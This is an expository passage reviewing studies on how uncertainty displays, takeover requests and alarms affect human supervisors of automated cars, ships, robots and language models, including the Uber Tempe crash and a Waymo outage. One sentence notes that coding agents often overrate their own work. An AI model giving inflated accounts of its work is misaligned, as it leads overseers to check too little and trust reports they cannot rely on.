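Drivers with the heartbeat display solved fewer search problems than the control group, even in clear air. They spent 12% of the time before the takeover request looking at the display. That is about seven seconds of every minute, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 225 meters. They also rated the drive as taking significantly more effort, and they particularly disliked having to keep checking the display for changes.

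Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep doing this for long, especially in a car that drives well. They suggest displays that drivers can see in their peripheral vision. These would leave more time for the road and other tasks, but designers would have to check that drivers still notice when the display changes.

Supervisors usually have more time on ships. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of a system that automatically avoids collisions and groundings. They used 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and four levels of display detail, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The experiment therefore mainly tested showing the system's reasons rather than its uncertainty.

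More detail improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made the situation harder to understand, but with the extra detail, it did not make the system's reasoning harder to understand. However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning.

A navigator may study a screen for longer without feeling any increase in workload. The extra time does no harm if the other ship is ten minutes away, but a driver with seven seconds to act doesn't have it. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care in applications where time is short.

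van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, also includes a systematic review of 17 articles, which found that transparency generally helped awareness and performance without adding to workload. In another experiment on ships, the benefits were less consistent. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, added layers of information to a collision-avoidance display. Participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness. The researchers also noticed a tendency toward passive decision-making. A clear picture of what the machine plans to do may make it easier to understand the plan, but also easier to accept it without forming one's own.

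Designers could reduce the load by showing less when the operator is busy. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) reviews 100 studies of autonomous ships and proposes an interface that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. But if a warning about poor visibility is missing from the screen, the operator may not know whether visibility is good or the interface has hidden the warning to avoid overloading them.

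### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Operators who pay attention to a display can also be misled by it. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested both possibilities with 155 people recruited online. Participants guided a simulated robot across a map that stayed dark until the robot had explored it. They could drive the robot, let it drive itself, or abort the task. Craters ended the task in failure, and debris pushed the robot off course when it was driving itself.

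In some tasks, a sentence above the map described the robot's confidence in reaching the goal as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". For some participants, the software chose the rating by simulating 100 trips on that map and calculating the outcome-assessment score that Israelsen and colleagues developed. For others, it chose at random. Everyone also did some tasks without a confidence rating.

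Participants failed significantly less often with the calculated reports than with no reports. They did more of the driving themselves when the robot's confidence was "bad" or "very bad", and left more of it to the robot when confidence was higher. They also aborted more tasks, which saves the robot but leaves the job undone, so the fall in failures overstates the gain.

People tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. Some of the calculated reports were probably wrong too, because the simulations behind them assumed that the robot would follow its plan, and some of the robots instead moved at random half of the time, on average. Participants couldn't easily tell which reports were wrong, because most of the map was dark and they had little other information.

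In a different experiment, people had enough information to judge the advice for themselves. For *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) asked 100 young adults to choose the best of 15 prescription drug plans in 45 seconds. A computer suggested one, and participants could agree, disagree, or look at some alternatives first. Four groups each saw the computer's confidence in a different form (a number, a pie chart, a word label or a cartoon face), and a fifth group didn't see it.

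In half of the 60 trials, the displayed confidence was accurate, so the computer was right in 25% of the trials marked 25%. In the other half, it was right in 67% of trials at every level of displayed confidence. The type of display made no difference to trust, agreement with the computer or accuracy. Even the group without a display agreed with the computer more often when it was more reliable, presumably because they could compare its suggestion with the table of plans. Price doubted whether the other participants had used the display at all.

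These results suggest that a confidence display influences operators most when they can't see the situation for themselves. That is also when they are least able to notice that the display is wrong. Many remote supervisors work in these conditions.

A display that marks the wrong trips as risky can be worse than no display. Suppose a robot completes 90 of 100 trips on its own, and a person driving it by hand completes 80% of the trips they take over. An accurate display marks 20 trips as risky. The robot would complete 12 of these and 78 of the other 80. If the person takes over the 20 risky trips, they complete 16, and the total rises from 90 to 94. If the display instead marks 20 trips at random, the robot would have completed about 18 of them, so taking over lowers the total to about 88.

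Pilots have similarly performed worse when given bad advice. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes another icing experiment, in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a "status" display that described the problem, and nine had a "command" display that gave them an action to take. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than pilots without one, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

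Pilots can act on a command faster than on a description because they don't have to work out what to do, but working it out can help them notice when the advice doesn't fit. Designers of remote-assistance prompts also have to choose between describing a scene and proposing a maneuver.

Even a faithful display of a system's confidence can mislead operators if the system's estimate is wrong. Coding agents often overrate their work, so a developer who sees an agent's own estimate next to each finished change may trust its apparent precision and check too little.

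### Numbers, words, colors and faces

Designers have to choose a format as well as how much to show. In a separate experiment, Price measured how quickly people could read different formats. Thirty participants saw pictures representing confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%, and pressed a key to identify the level. They then did the same task while playing a block-matching game, to simulate an operator with other work to do.

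When reading the display was the only task, people took about 1.1 seconds to read a number or a word label, 1.4 seconds for a face and 1.5 seconds for a patch of color. Adding a number to a pie chart cut the time from 1.3 seconds to 1.1. During the game, people took 1.6 seconds to read the pie chart with a number, and 1.9 to 2.0 seconds for the plain pie chart, the face and the word label with a number.

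The reading times don't support Price's expectation that faces would work especially well, which was based on the theory that people process facial expressions automatically. Color may have been slow to read because people had to remember which percentage each color meant. Red might work better as a simple sign of danger than as a code for 25%.

Reading speed is only part of what makes a format useful. In Price's experiment with the drug plans, the format had no measurable effect on decisions. Formats also differ in the information they convey. The heartbeat can improve the driver's resolution by separating better conditions from worse ones. A driver can tell that 110 heartbeats a minute is worse than 80, but not how often the car fails at 110.

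A percentage can convey the odds, but it may look more precise than the underlying estimate is. Words avoid this problem but are coarse. In Conlon and colleagues' study, "fair" covered a quarter of the scale. Like the delivery truck's score, the words also depended on a minimum acceptable result, which the researchers had set themselves.

### One score or many

An answer from a language model can contain several claims, some much less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing people which parts of an answer are uncertain helps them. They asked 192 people who did not work in medicine to answer eight difficult medical questions, using answers from GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

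The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48 and showed everyone the same answers. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The last group saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

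| | No uncertainty shown | One score | A score for each argument | Shading for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. The shading made people agree with the model more, even though it showed the model's uncertainty. Agreement was higher both when the model was right (89%, compared with 83% in the group shown no uncertainty) and when it was wrong (57%, compared with 52%). This supports the objection that explanations can persuade people without informing them.

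The way the software calculated the shading may have contributed. It used the probability the model gave to each word, which is not the probability that a claim is true. A model might split its probability between "illness" and "disease", a choice that makes no difference to the patient, and then give a high probability to a wrong dose. A reader would see light red shading on the harmless word but no warning on the wrong dose.

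By contrast, people who saw the diagram clicked on links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. But the scores came from the model's own statements about its uncertainty, so they couldn't replace an independent source.

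The drop in searches can also be read more favorably. People with the diagram searched in 16% of cases when the model was right and 34% when it was wrong, so some of the searches they skipped were unnecessary. Avoiding those is a proper use of an uncertainty display. People with the diagram may have saved effort, but they didn't give more correct answers.

The experiment can't show whether more detail is better or worse in general, because the displays also looked different and the software calculated uncertainty differently for the shading. The researchers also deliberately kept the model's overconfident answers, since real systems produce them. A well-calibrated display with the same amount of detail might have helped people more.

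### Trust, reliance and results

Researchers often call a display successful because it "improves trust calibration". That phrase can refer to several outcomes that don't always change together. People may report more trust in a system, rely on it more, get better at telling when it will fail, or achieve better results with it.

| Study | Reported trust | Reliance | Telling good cases from bad | Joint result |
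|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunze and colleagues | Varied with the fog only with the display | Less side work and more watching in fog | More correct answers about the traffic | More time to spare at takeover |
| Conlon and colleagues | No significant change | More manual driving when reported confidence was low | Not measured separately | Fewer failures, more aborted tasks |
| Price | No effect | No effect | No significant effect | No effect on accuracy |
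| Villavicencio and colleagues | No effect | More agreement with word shading, less checking with the diagram | No significant effect | No effect on accuracy |

In Conlon and colleagues' study, confidence reports changed how people used the robot, and fewer tasks ended in failure. The reports had almost no effect on how capable and reliable people thought the robot was, while its driving ability had a large effect. Someone who measured only reported trust would have missed the reports' benefits.

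Results on failure detection are the hardest to find in these studies. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, a takeover request alerted drivers to the car's failure, so they didn't have to notice it themselves. Drivers' answers to questions about nearby traffic are a useful sign of awareness, but they don't show that a driver would notice a failure without an alarm.

Measures of reliance can also miss an improvement. Suppose an aid gives good advice in 90 of 100 cases. One operator follows 81 of the 90 good recommendations and 9 of the 10 bad ones. Another follows all 90 good ones and none of the bad. Both comply in 90 cases, so their compliance rates would not show that the second operator is better at telling good advice from bad.

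In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) tested a highly reliable but imperfect aid in a simple ship-collision task. The aid's recommendations sometimes came with a confidence measure that reflected how difficult the case was. The measure didn't increase overall compliance with the recommendations, which isn't necessarily bad. But it also didn't make the ships' maneuvers safer, which is stronger evidence that it failed to help.

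Background knowledge was more useful in a later experiment on a similar task. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told participants in advance which features of the situation the aid based its recommendations on. People who knew this followed the aid more and performed better. The two experiments don't compare the methods directly, but a confidence figure may mean more to someone who knows what the system takes into account.

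Good results also depend on how well the operator can do the task after doubting the machine. In the example of the 100 trips, the accurate display added four successes because the person could complete 16 of the 20 risky trips. If the person could complete only 10, taking over all 20 would lower the total from 90 to 88, even with an accurate display. This may help explain why instructor pilots benefited from a confidence display, while people without medical training didn't answer medical questions any better.

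Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different ideas but measure them in largely the same way. Trust calibration concerns a person's opinion of a system, while appropriate reliance concerns whether they use it when they should. A typical experiment varies the system's reliability and counts how often people follow it, and researchers have used that count as evidence of both.

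The scoring in Conlon and colleagues' experiment shows why this is a problem. The researchers measured "objective trust" by comparing the number of moves made by the robot with the number made by the person:

(robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

Objective trust runs from −1, when the person does all of the driving, to 1, when the robot does. Participants started each task with 5 points, lost 0.1 for every move they made by hand, and lost all 5 if the task failed. Suppose a route takes 30 moves and the person never falls into a crater. Someone who drives the whole way by hand loses 3 points, so driving by hand is the better choice only if the robot's chance of failure is above 60%. A participant who puts that chance at 5% and one who puts it at 50% should both let the robot drive, and both would score 1 for objective trust although they have very different opinions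 of the robot.

Researchers could ask participants to estimate the robot's chance of success before they choose who drives. They could then tell whether a bad decision came from a wrong estimate or from how the person weighed the possible gains and losses. A better display might correct a wrong estimate, but correcting the choice might require changing the rewards.

Frequent questions about trust have a cost too. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, an experimenter repeatedly asked drivers how far they trusted the car, which might have prompted them to pay more attention to it. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, want to reduce such interruptions by estimating trust with a mathematical model. They used data from 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors. A simple form of the model is

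next trust = *a* × current trust + *b* × performance + *c*

The values of *a*, *b* and *c* can differ between good and poor performance, so the model can represent people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. An interface could use the model's estimate of trust to decide when a supervisor needs more information. It would still need a separate measure of whether the supervisor catches failures, because even a perfect estimate of trust wouldn't show that.

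Benk and Sokol also question whether calibrated trust is always the right goal. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly measures the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker's trust in the AI's measurement was justified, but distance was only part of the decision.

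Their argument is conceptual, and they accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems. One such problem is whether a robot will reach its goal without falling into a crater. Many of the questions supervisors face from minute to minute are also well defined. A ship's display can show how likely a turn is to avoid a collision, and the navigator can learn how far to trust that figure. But deciding whether to slow down, wait for the weather to clear or call the master may depend on factors left out of the system's calculation.

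## Warnings and requests to take over

An operator can go a long time without looking at a display of the system's uncertainty. A warning interrupts whatever the operator is doing, and a takeover request is also an instruction to take control, usually within a few seconds.

The system must first detect that it is reaching a limit and sound an alert. The person must then notice the alert, understand what is wrong, decide what to do and do it. A delay at any step leaves less time for the steps after it. If the person doesn't respond, the system needs a fallback, such as stopping at the side of the road. In a silent failure, the system doesn't detect the limit, so it gives no alert.

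### Where the seconds go

Suppose a car gives seven seconds' notice of a stopped truck while its driver is reading a tablet. The driver might need half a second to look up, a second to put the tablet down and take the wheel, a second to see which lanes are free, and half a second to choose between braking and steering. These steps take three seconds and leave four for the maneuver. If the car detects the truck two seconds later, the driver still needs three seconds for these steps and has only two left for the maneuver.

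These figures are invented, but drivers in a study by Kunze and colleagues also had seven seconds' notice, and they began to respond after a little over two seconds on average. A driver who reacts quickly may not have completed every step, since people can grab the wheel before they understand why they need to.

Drivers can take much longer to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over in non-critical situations, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest might have been faster in an emergency, so drivers don't necessarily need 25.7 seconds. Still, a car that allows only enough time for the average driver will sometimes reach its limit before the driver is ready.

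### The ten-second rule

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets a timetable for it:

| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, shut off films and games on its built-in screens, and keep driving |
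| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning, including a signal that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver has not taken over |
| During that maneuver | Turn on the hazard lights, slow down fairly gently and stop in the safest place it can reach |

The ten-second wait gives the driver time to take over before the car starts to stop. The car may skip the wait only after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes.

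If a limit is known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before that point even if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 meters in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 meters per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this maneuver, takes about another 160 meters. The request therefore has to come more than half a kilometer before the exit.

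The regulation requires the sensors of a car at that speed to have a range of only 150 meters. If the car first detects a stopped truck at that distance, it can't give the driver ten seconds to take over, so it has to avoid the truck by itself. Braking at 5 meters per second squared would stop it in about 130 meters. The regulation therefore reserves takeover requests for problems that develop more slowly and does not let the manufacturer rely on the driver in a sudden emergency.

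When lane markings disappear or the weather turns bad, an automated car must request that the driver take over as soon as it detects the problem, then keep driving while it waits. It may drive for ten seconds or more in conditions it has just identified as unsuitable, and it may slow down to make this safer.

The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. If it doesn't detect at least two signs of availability in 30 seconds, such as blinking or a head movement, it must give a warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must request a takeover. When the driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the car normally has to confirm that they are attentive, for instance that they are looking at the road, before it switches off automated driving. These checks cover the steps of noticing and acting, but a camera can't show whether someone looking at the road understands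 what is wrong.

The takeover request must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Text is optional, so a car can meet the rules without giving the driver the reason for the request, but its data recorder must store whether the cause was a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or the driver's behavior.

Newer UN rules cover automated driving more broadly. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported the adoption of the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026. One of them, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of the notification, a period that began in the summer.

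The new rules are separate from Regulation 157, which has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). Regulation 157's limits of four and ten seconds still apply to systems approved under it. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the new rules as relying less on strict tests and more on safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the product is safe. A manufacturer may therefore have to argue that its drivers get enough time, rather than meet a fixed limit as it would under Regulation 157.

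Takeovers will continue under the new rules. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let a car respond to instructions from a road-safety agent, such as an officer directing traffic, by handing control to a "fallback user". Amendments from May 2026 listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) still include a criterion for where the user is looking.

### When a reason helps

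In *Evaluation of the effects of age-friendly human-machine interfaces on the driver's takeover performance*, Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019) tested four interfaces in a simulator with 76 younger and older drivers. One gave only a basic takeover request, one added the reason for it, one added the state of the vehicle, and one added both. The interface with both did best overall, with better takeovers, lower reported workload and more favorable opinions. This suggests that giving a reason doesn't have to burden the driver, but part of the benefit may have come from the information about the vehicle.

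The wording of a reason also affects how drivers respond. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested spoken messages with 64 people in a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only why ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the message more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. Because the car was already braking, the experiment is better evidence of how reasons affect control of the car than of how they affect the speed of a takeover.

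People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so "Lane closed ahead, move left" takes about two seconds to hear. A driver with ten seconds to respond has time to hear it, particularly if the message plays while they are putting down a tablet. With only two and a half seconds, the driver would still be listening when they should be braking, so a short tone, or a tone from the direction of the hazard, is more useful.

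Giving the reason for a takeover request helps most when the driver can't see the problem. If a radar fails on a clear, empty road and the car only asks the driver to take over, the driver may look up, find nothing wrong and wait. Adding "radar failure" to the request explains why they should take over anyway. The reason is less useful when the driver can already see the problem, such as a truck blocking the lane.

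An instruction without an explanation also works well when the right first action is the same whatever the cause. Taking hold of the wheel is nearly always a sensible first action, which is a good argument for the UN's picture of hands and a wheel.

When an emergency leaves no time to explain a warning, the driver can learn the reason for it beforehand or afterwards. A class can teach what the few most urgent signals mean. A message after the takeover can explain what happened, which might stop the driver from treating a correct alert as a false alarm.

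### What false alarms do to the next response

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 of them are failures. A detector catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 good decisions. Only 16 of its 114 alerts, or 14%, are real, even though an engineer might describe it as catching 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The proportion of alerts that are real is low because failures are rare. To raise it to half while still catching 16 failures, the engineer would have to cut false alarms from 98 to 16, a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%.

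The detector is still informative. An alert raises the chance of a failure from 2% to 14%, and only 4 of the 886 decisions without an alert are failures. A supervisor who checks every alert makes about six needless checks for each failure found. This is worthwhile if a failure is more than about six times as bad as a needless check, which is usually true on a road or in a chemical plant.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the percentage of true alarms, so those whose alarms were usually false ignored most of them.

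If a supervisor did the same with the detector above and couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, they would respond to 14% of the 114 alerts, or 16, and only about two of those would be real failures. With a stricter detector that caught only 12 failures and raised 12 false alarms, the same supervisor would respond to half of the alerts and so to 6 real failures, about three times as many.

Experienced operators can do better than the students. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined records of alerts about aircraft on converging paths. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but the study found no sign that controllers at centers with more false alerts responded less often or later to true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They continuously watched their own radar picture, so they didn't depend on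 the alert to find a conflict.

False alarms therefore probably do the most harm to people who have other work and no quick way to check. Giving the reason for an alert can help them, even if reading it would take too long in an emergency. If an alert shows the object that the software is unsure about, a remote assistant can dismiss an alert caused by a shadow in a second or two and keep checking the others. Engineers can also reserve the loud alarm for the most probable or most urgent cases and show the others silently. Suppressing doubtful alerts is riskier, as a crash in Arizona showed.

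### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Its only operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her from then on:

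| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
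| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not use her movement to predict her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

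The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that this would no longer work and a collision was imminent. It then did nothing for one second, a delay called "action suppression" that Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. During the delay, the software could check whether the hazard was real and the operator could take over, but the system did not signal to the operator that the delay had begun.

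The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then, hard braking within Uber's limits could not prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. The software instead sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

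She had been looking down from about 6 seconds before the impact until 1 second before it, toward the bottom of the center console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and had glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes.

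The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked the video from the cameras facing the operators. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, attributes the crash to the organization as well as the machine.

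### What an earlier warning could have changed

Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system signaled that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. Responding that quickly before the crash would have been enough only if the warning had come early.

The car was traveling at about 44 mph, or 20 meters per second. At the braking rate police determined was possible on that road, it could have stopped in about 21 meters. The table shows roughly what would have happened if the car had kept a constant speed until the operator braked fully, one, two or three seconds after a warning.

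| Possible moment for a warning | Seconds before impact | Brakes after 1 second | Brakes after 2 seconds | Brakes after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detection | 5.6 | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| Classification begins to alternate | 3.8 | Stops in time | Stops in time | Hits her at 23 mph |
| Volvo's own collision warning | 2.5 | Stops in time | Hits her at 32 mph | Too late to brake |
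| Software recognizes the emergency | 1.2 | Hits her at 40 mph | Too late to brake | Too late to brake |
| Actual alarm | 0.2 | Too late to brake | Too late to brake | Too late to brake |

An alarm at the start of the delay, rather than the end, would therefore probably not have let the operator stop in time. It might still have made a difference, because Herzberg was almost out of the car's way. Macrae cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet, which takes about half a second.

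A warning at the first detection would have left plenty of time, but nothing detected at that point justified one. The software had classified the object as a vehicle outside the car's path, which must have happened many times on every trip, and an alarm each time would have become useless within an hour.

The alternating classification looks like a better trigger, since it showed that the software couldn't reliably identify what it was tracking. An alert at 3.8 seconds would have been a simple way for the system to report its own uncertainty. The alert's value would depend on how often classifications alternated on ordinary trips. If they alternated for every cyclist and trash can, operators would have learned to ignore it too.

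Giving a reason for the warning would have added little at any of these moments. The street was lit, and the NTSB found that nothing blocked the operator's view. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. She needed to look up, and a plain tone could have prompted her to.

A tone like this can sound even if the car hasn't recognized a hazard. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime and notify a supervisor when an operator looks away from the road for several seconds. If a chime had sounded three seconds into the operator's last glance away before the crash, it would have come three seconds before the impact, earlier than Volvo's collision warning. But a chime can only make someone look, and some drivers in Victor and colleagues' study crashed while looking straight at the object.

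The car, a Volvo XC90, also came with automatic emergency braking that didn't need the operator. Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming ideal sensors and no response from the driver. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

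Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company told investigators that false alarms had not increased, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its headquarters.

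## How explanations affect the number of systems one person can supervise

The Uber operator in Tempe had one car to watch. A company saves little by replacing a car's driver with someone who watches that car full time, so it will want each person to supervise several vehicles. A clear explanation can shorten the time a person spends on each problem or show them which vehicles they can leave alone, but a long one may take more time to read than it saves.

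### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot goes on working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time the person then has to spend on it. The formula is

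fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

If a robot works alone for 4 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, fan-out is (0.5 + 4) / 0.5 = 9. While that robot works alone, the person has time to help eight others.

A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person can leave a robot alone for longer if it drives more slowly, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The person could then run more robots, but each would get less done.

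Interaction effort has four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. Suppose these take 3, 15, 7 and 5 seconds. If a short message naming the fault cuts the time to understand the situation to 5 seconds, the total falls from 30 seconds to 20, and fan-out rises from 9 to 13. If a long report instead adds 10 seconds of reading, fan-out falls from 9 to 7.

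Olsen and Goodrich think that the work of understanding the situation probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. This work also gets harder as the fleet grows, because a person can keep only so much in mind about each robot. Software can choose the next robot for the person, but the person may then need extra time to work out why it was chosen. The choice can also be poor. For example, software that always picks the robot making the least progress will keep returning to one with a bad wheel. A message such as "left wheel not turning" would explain the choice and let the person give up on the robot after one look.

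These arguments describe where the time goes, but the paper doesn't measure how much of it an explanation saves. A direct test would give people the same faults with and without an explanation, then compare how quickly they got the robot working and how often they chose the right remedy. Speed alone could mislead because people can act just as quickly on a wrong diagnosis.

Explanations can also change how long people will leave a robot alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can work by itself and how long the person thinks it can. Suppose a robot can work for 10 minutes and each intervention takes 1 minute, which allows a fan-out of 11. Someone who trusts the robot for only 4 minutes will check it too early and manage only 5. Someone who trusts it for 20 minutes will leave it idle about half the time. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older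 formulas overestimated fan-out, while a model that separated the two times did better. By this account, trusting the robots too little or too much directly reduces throughput.

### Requests that have to wait

The fan-out formula uses averages, so it leaves out the time robots spend waiting when several need help at once. Companies can reduce this waiting by sending all requests to one pool of assistants, so that anyone who is free can help when one city is busy. But the assistant who answers has probably not been following that car, and needs longer to understand the scene.

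Pooling assistants doesn't help if there are too few of them in total. For example, if something goes wrong in a city with 800 driverless cars, each car might request help 4 minutes after its last answer and wait until it gets a reply. Seventy assistants who need 30 seconds per request can answer at most 140 a minute, but the cars would send about 178 a minute if none had to wait for a free assistant. A queue builds up, and it stops growing only because waiting cars don't send new requests.

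Once the queue has settled, the 800 cars receive 140 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 800/140 = 5.7 minutes. It drives for 4 of those minutes. The remaining 1.7 minutes are the average time from request to answer, including the 30 seconds an assistant spends on the request.

Now suppose a clearer prompt cuts the handling time to 20 seconds:

| | 30 seconds per request | 20 seconds per request |
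|---|---|---|
| Most requests the assistants can answer | 140 a minute | 210 a minute |
| Requests the cars would send if nobody waited | 178 a minute | 185 a minute |
| Average time from request to answer | 1.7 minutes | Little more than 20 seconds |
| Cars driving at any moment | 560 | About 740 |

Saving 10 seconds of an assistant's time shortens the average response by about 80 seconds, because the assistants go from having too little capacity to having slightly more than enough. With only 400 cars, there would be hardly any queue with either prompt, and the clearer one would save just the 10 seconds. A company that tests a new prompt on a quiet day will therefore underestimate how much time it saves on a busy day.

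The calculation leaves out the quality of the answers. Accuracy may even improve if assistants save 10 seconds because they no longer have to search the scene, but it may fall if they save the time by hurrying. If the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a company that measured only throughput would still count the change as a success, but its assistants would give 3.7 wrong answers a minute instead of 1.4, and it would depend on the cars to reject them.

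### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a concentrated spike in requests that led to a backlog. In some cases, the slow responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

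Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or how long cars waited, so it is hard to tell whether the main problem was too many requests, too few assistants or slow handling. The average number of requests is a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs. If the 800 cars in the example normally made one request an hour each, about seven assistants could handle the requests, but the company would need 89 when each car made a new request four minutes after receiving its last answer.

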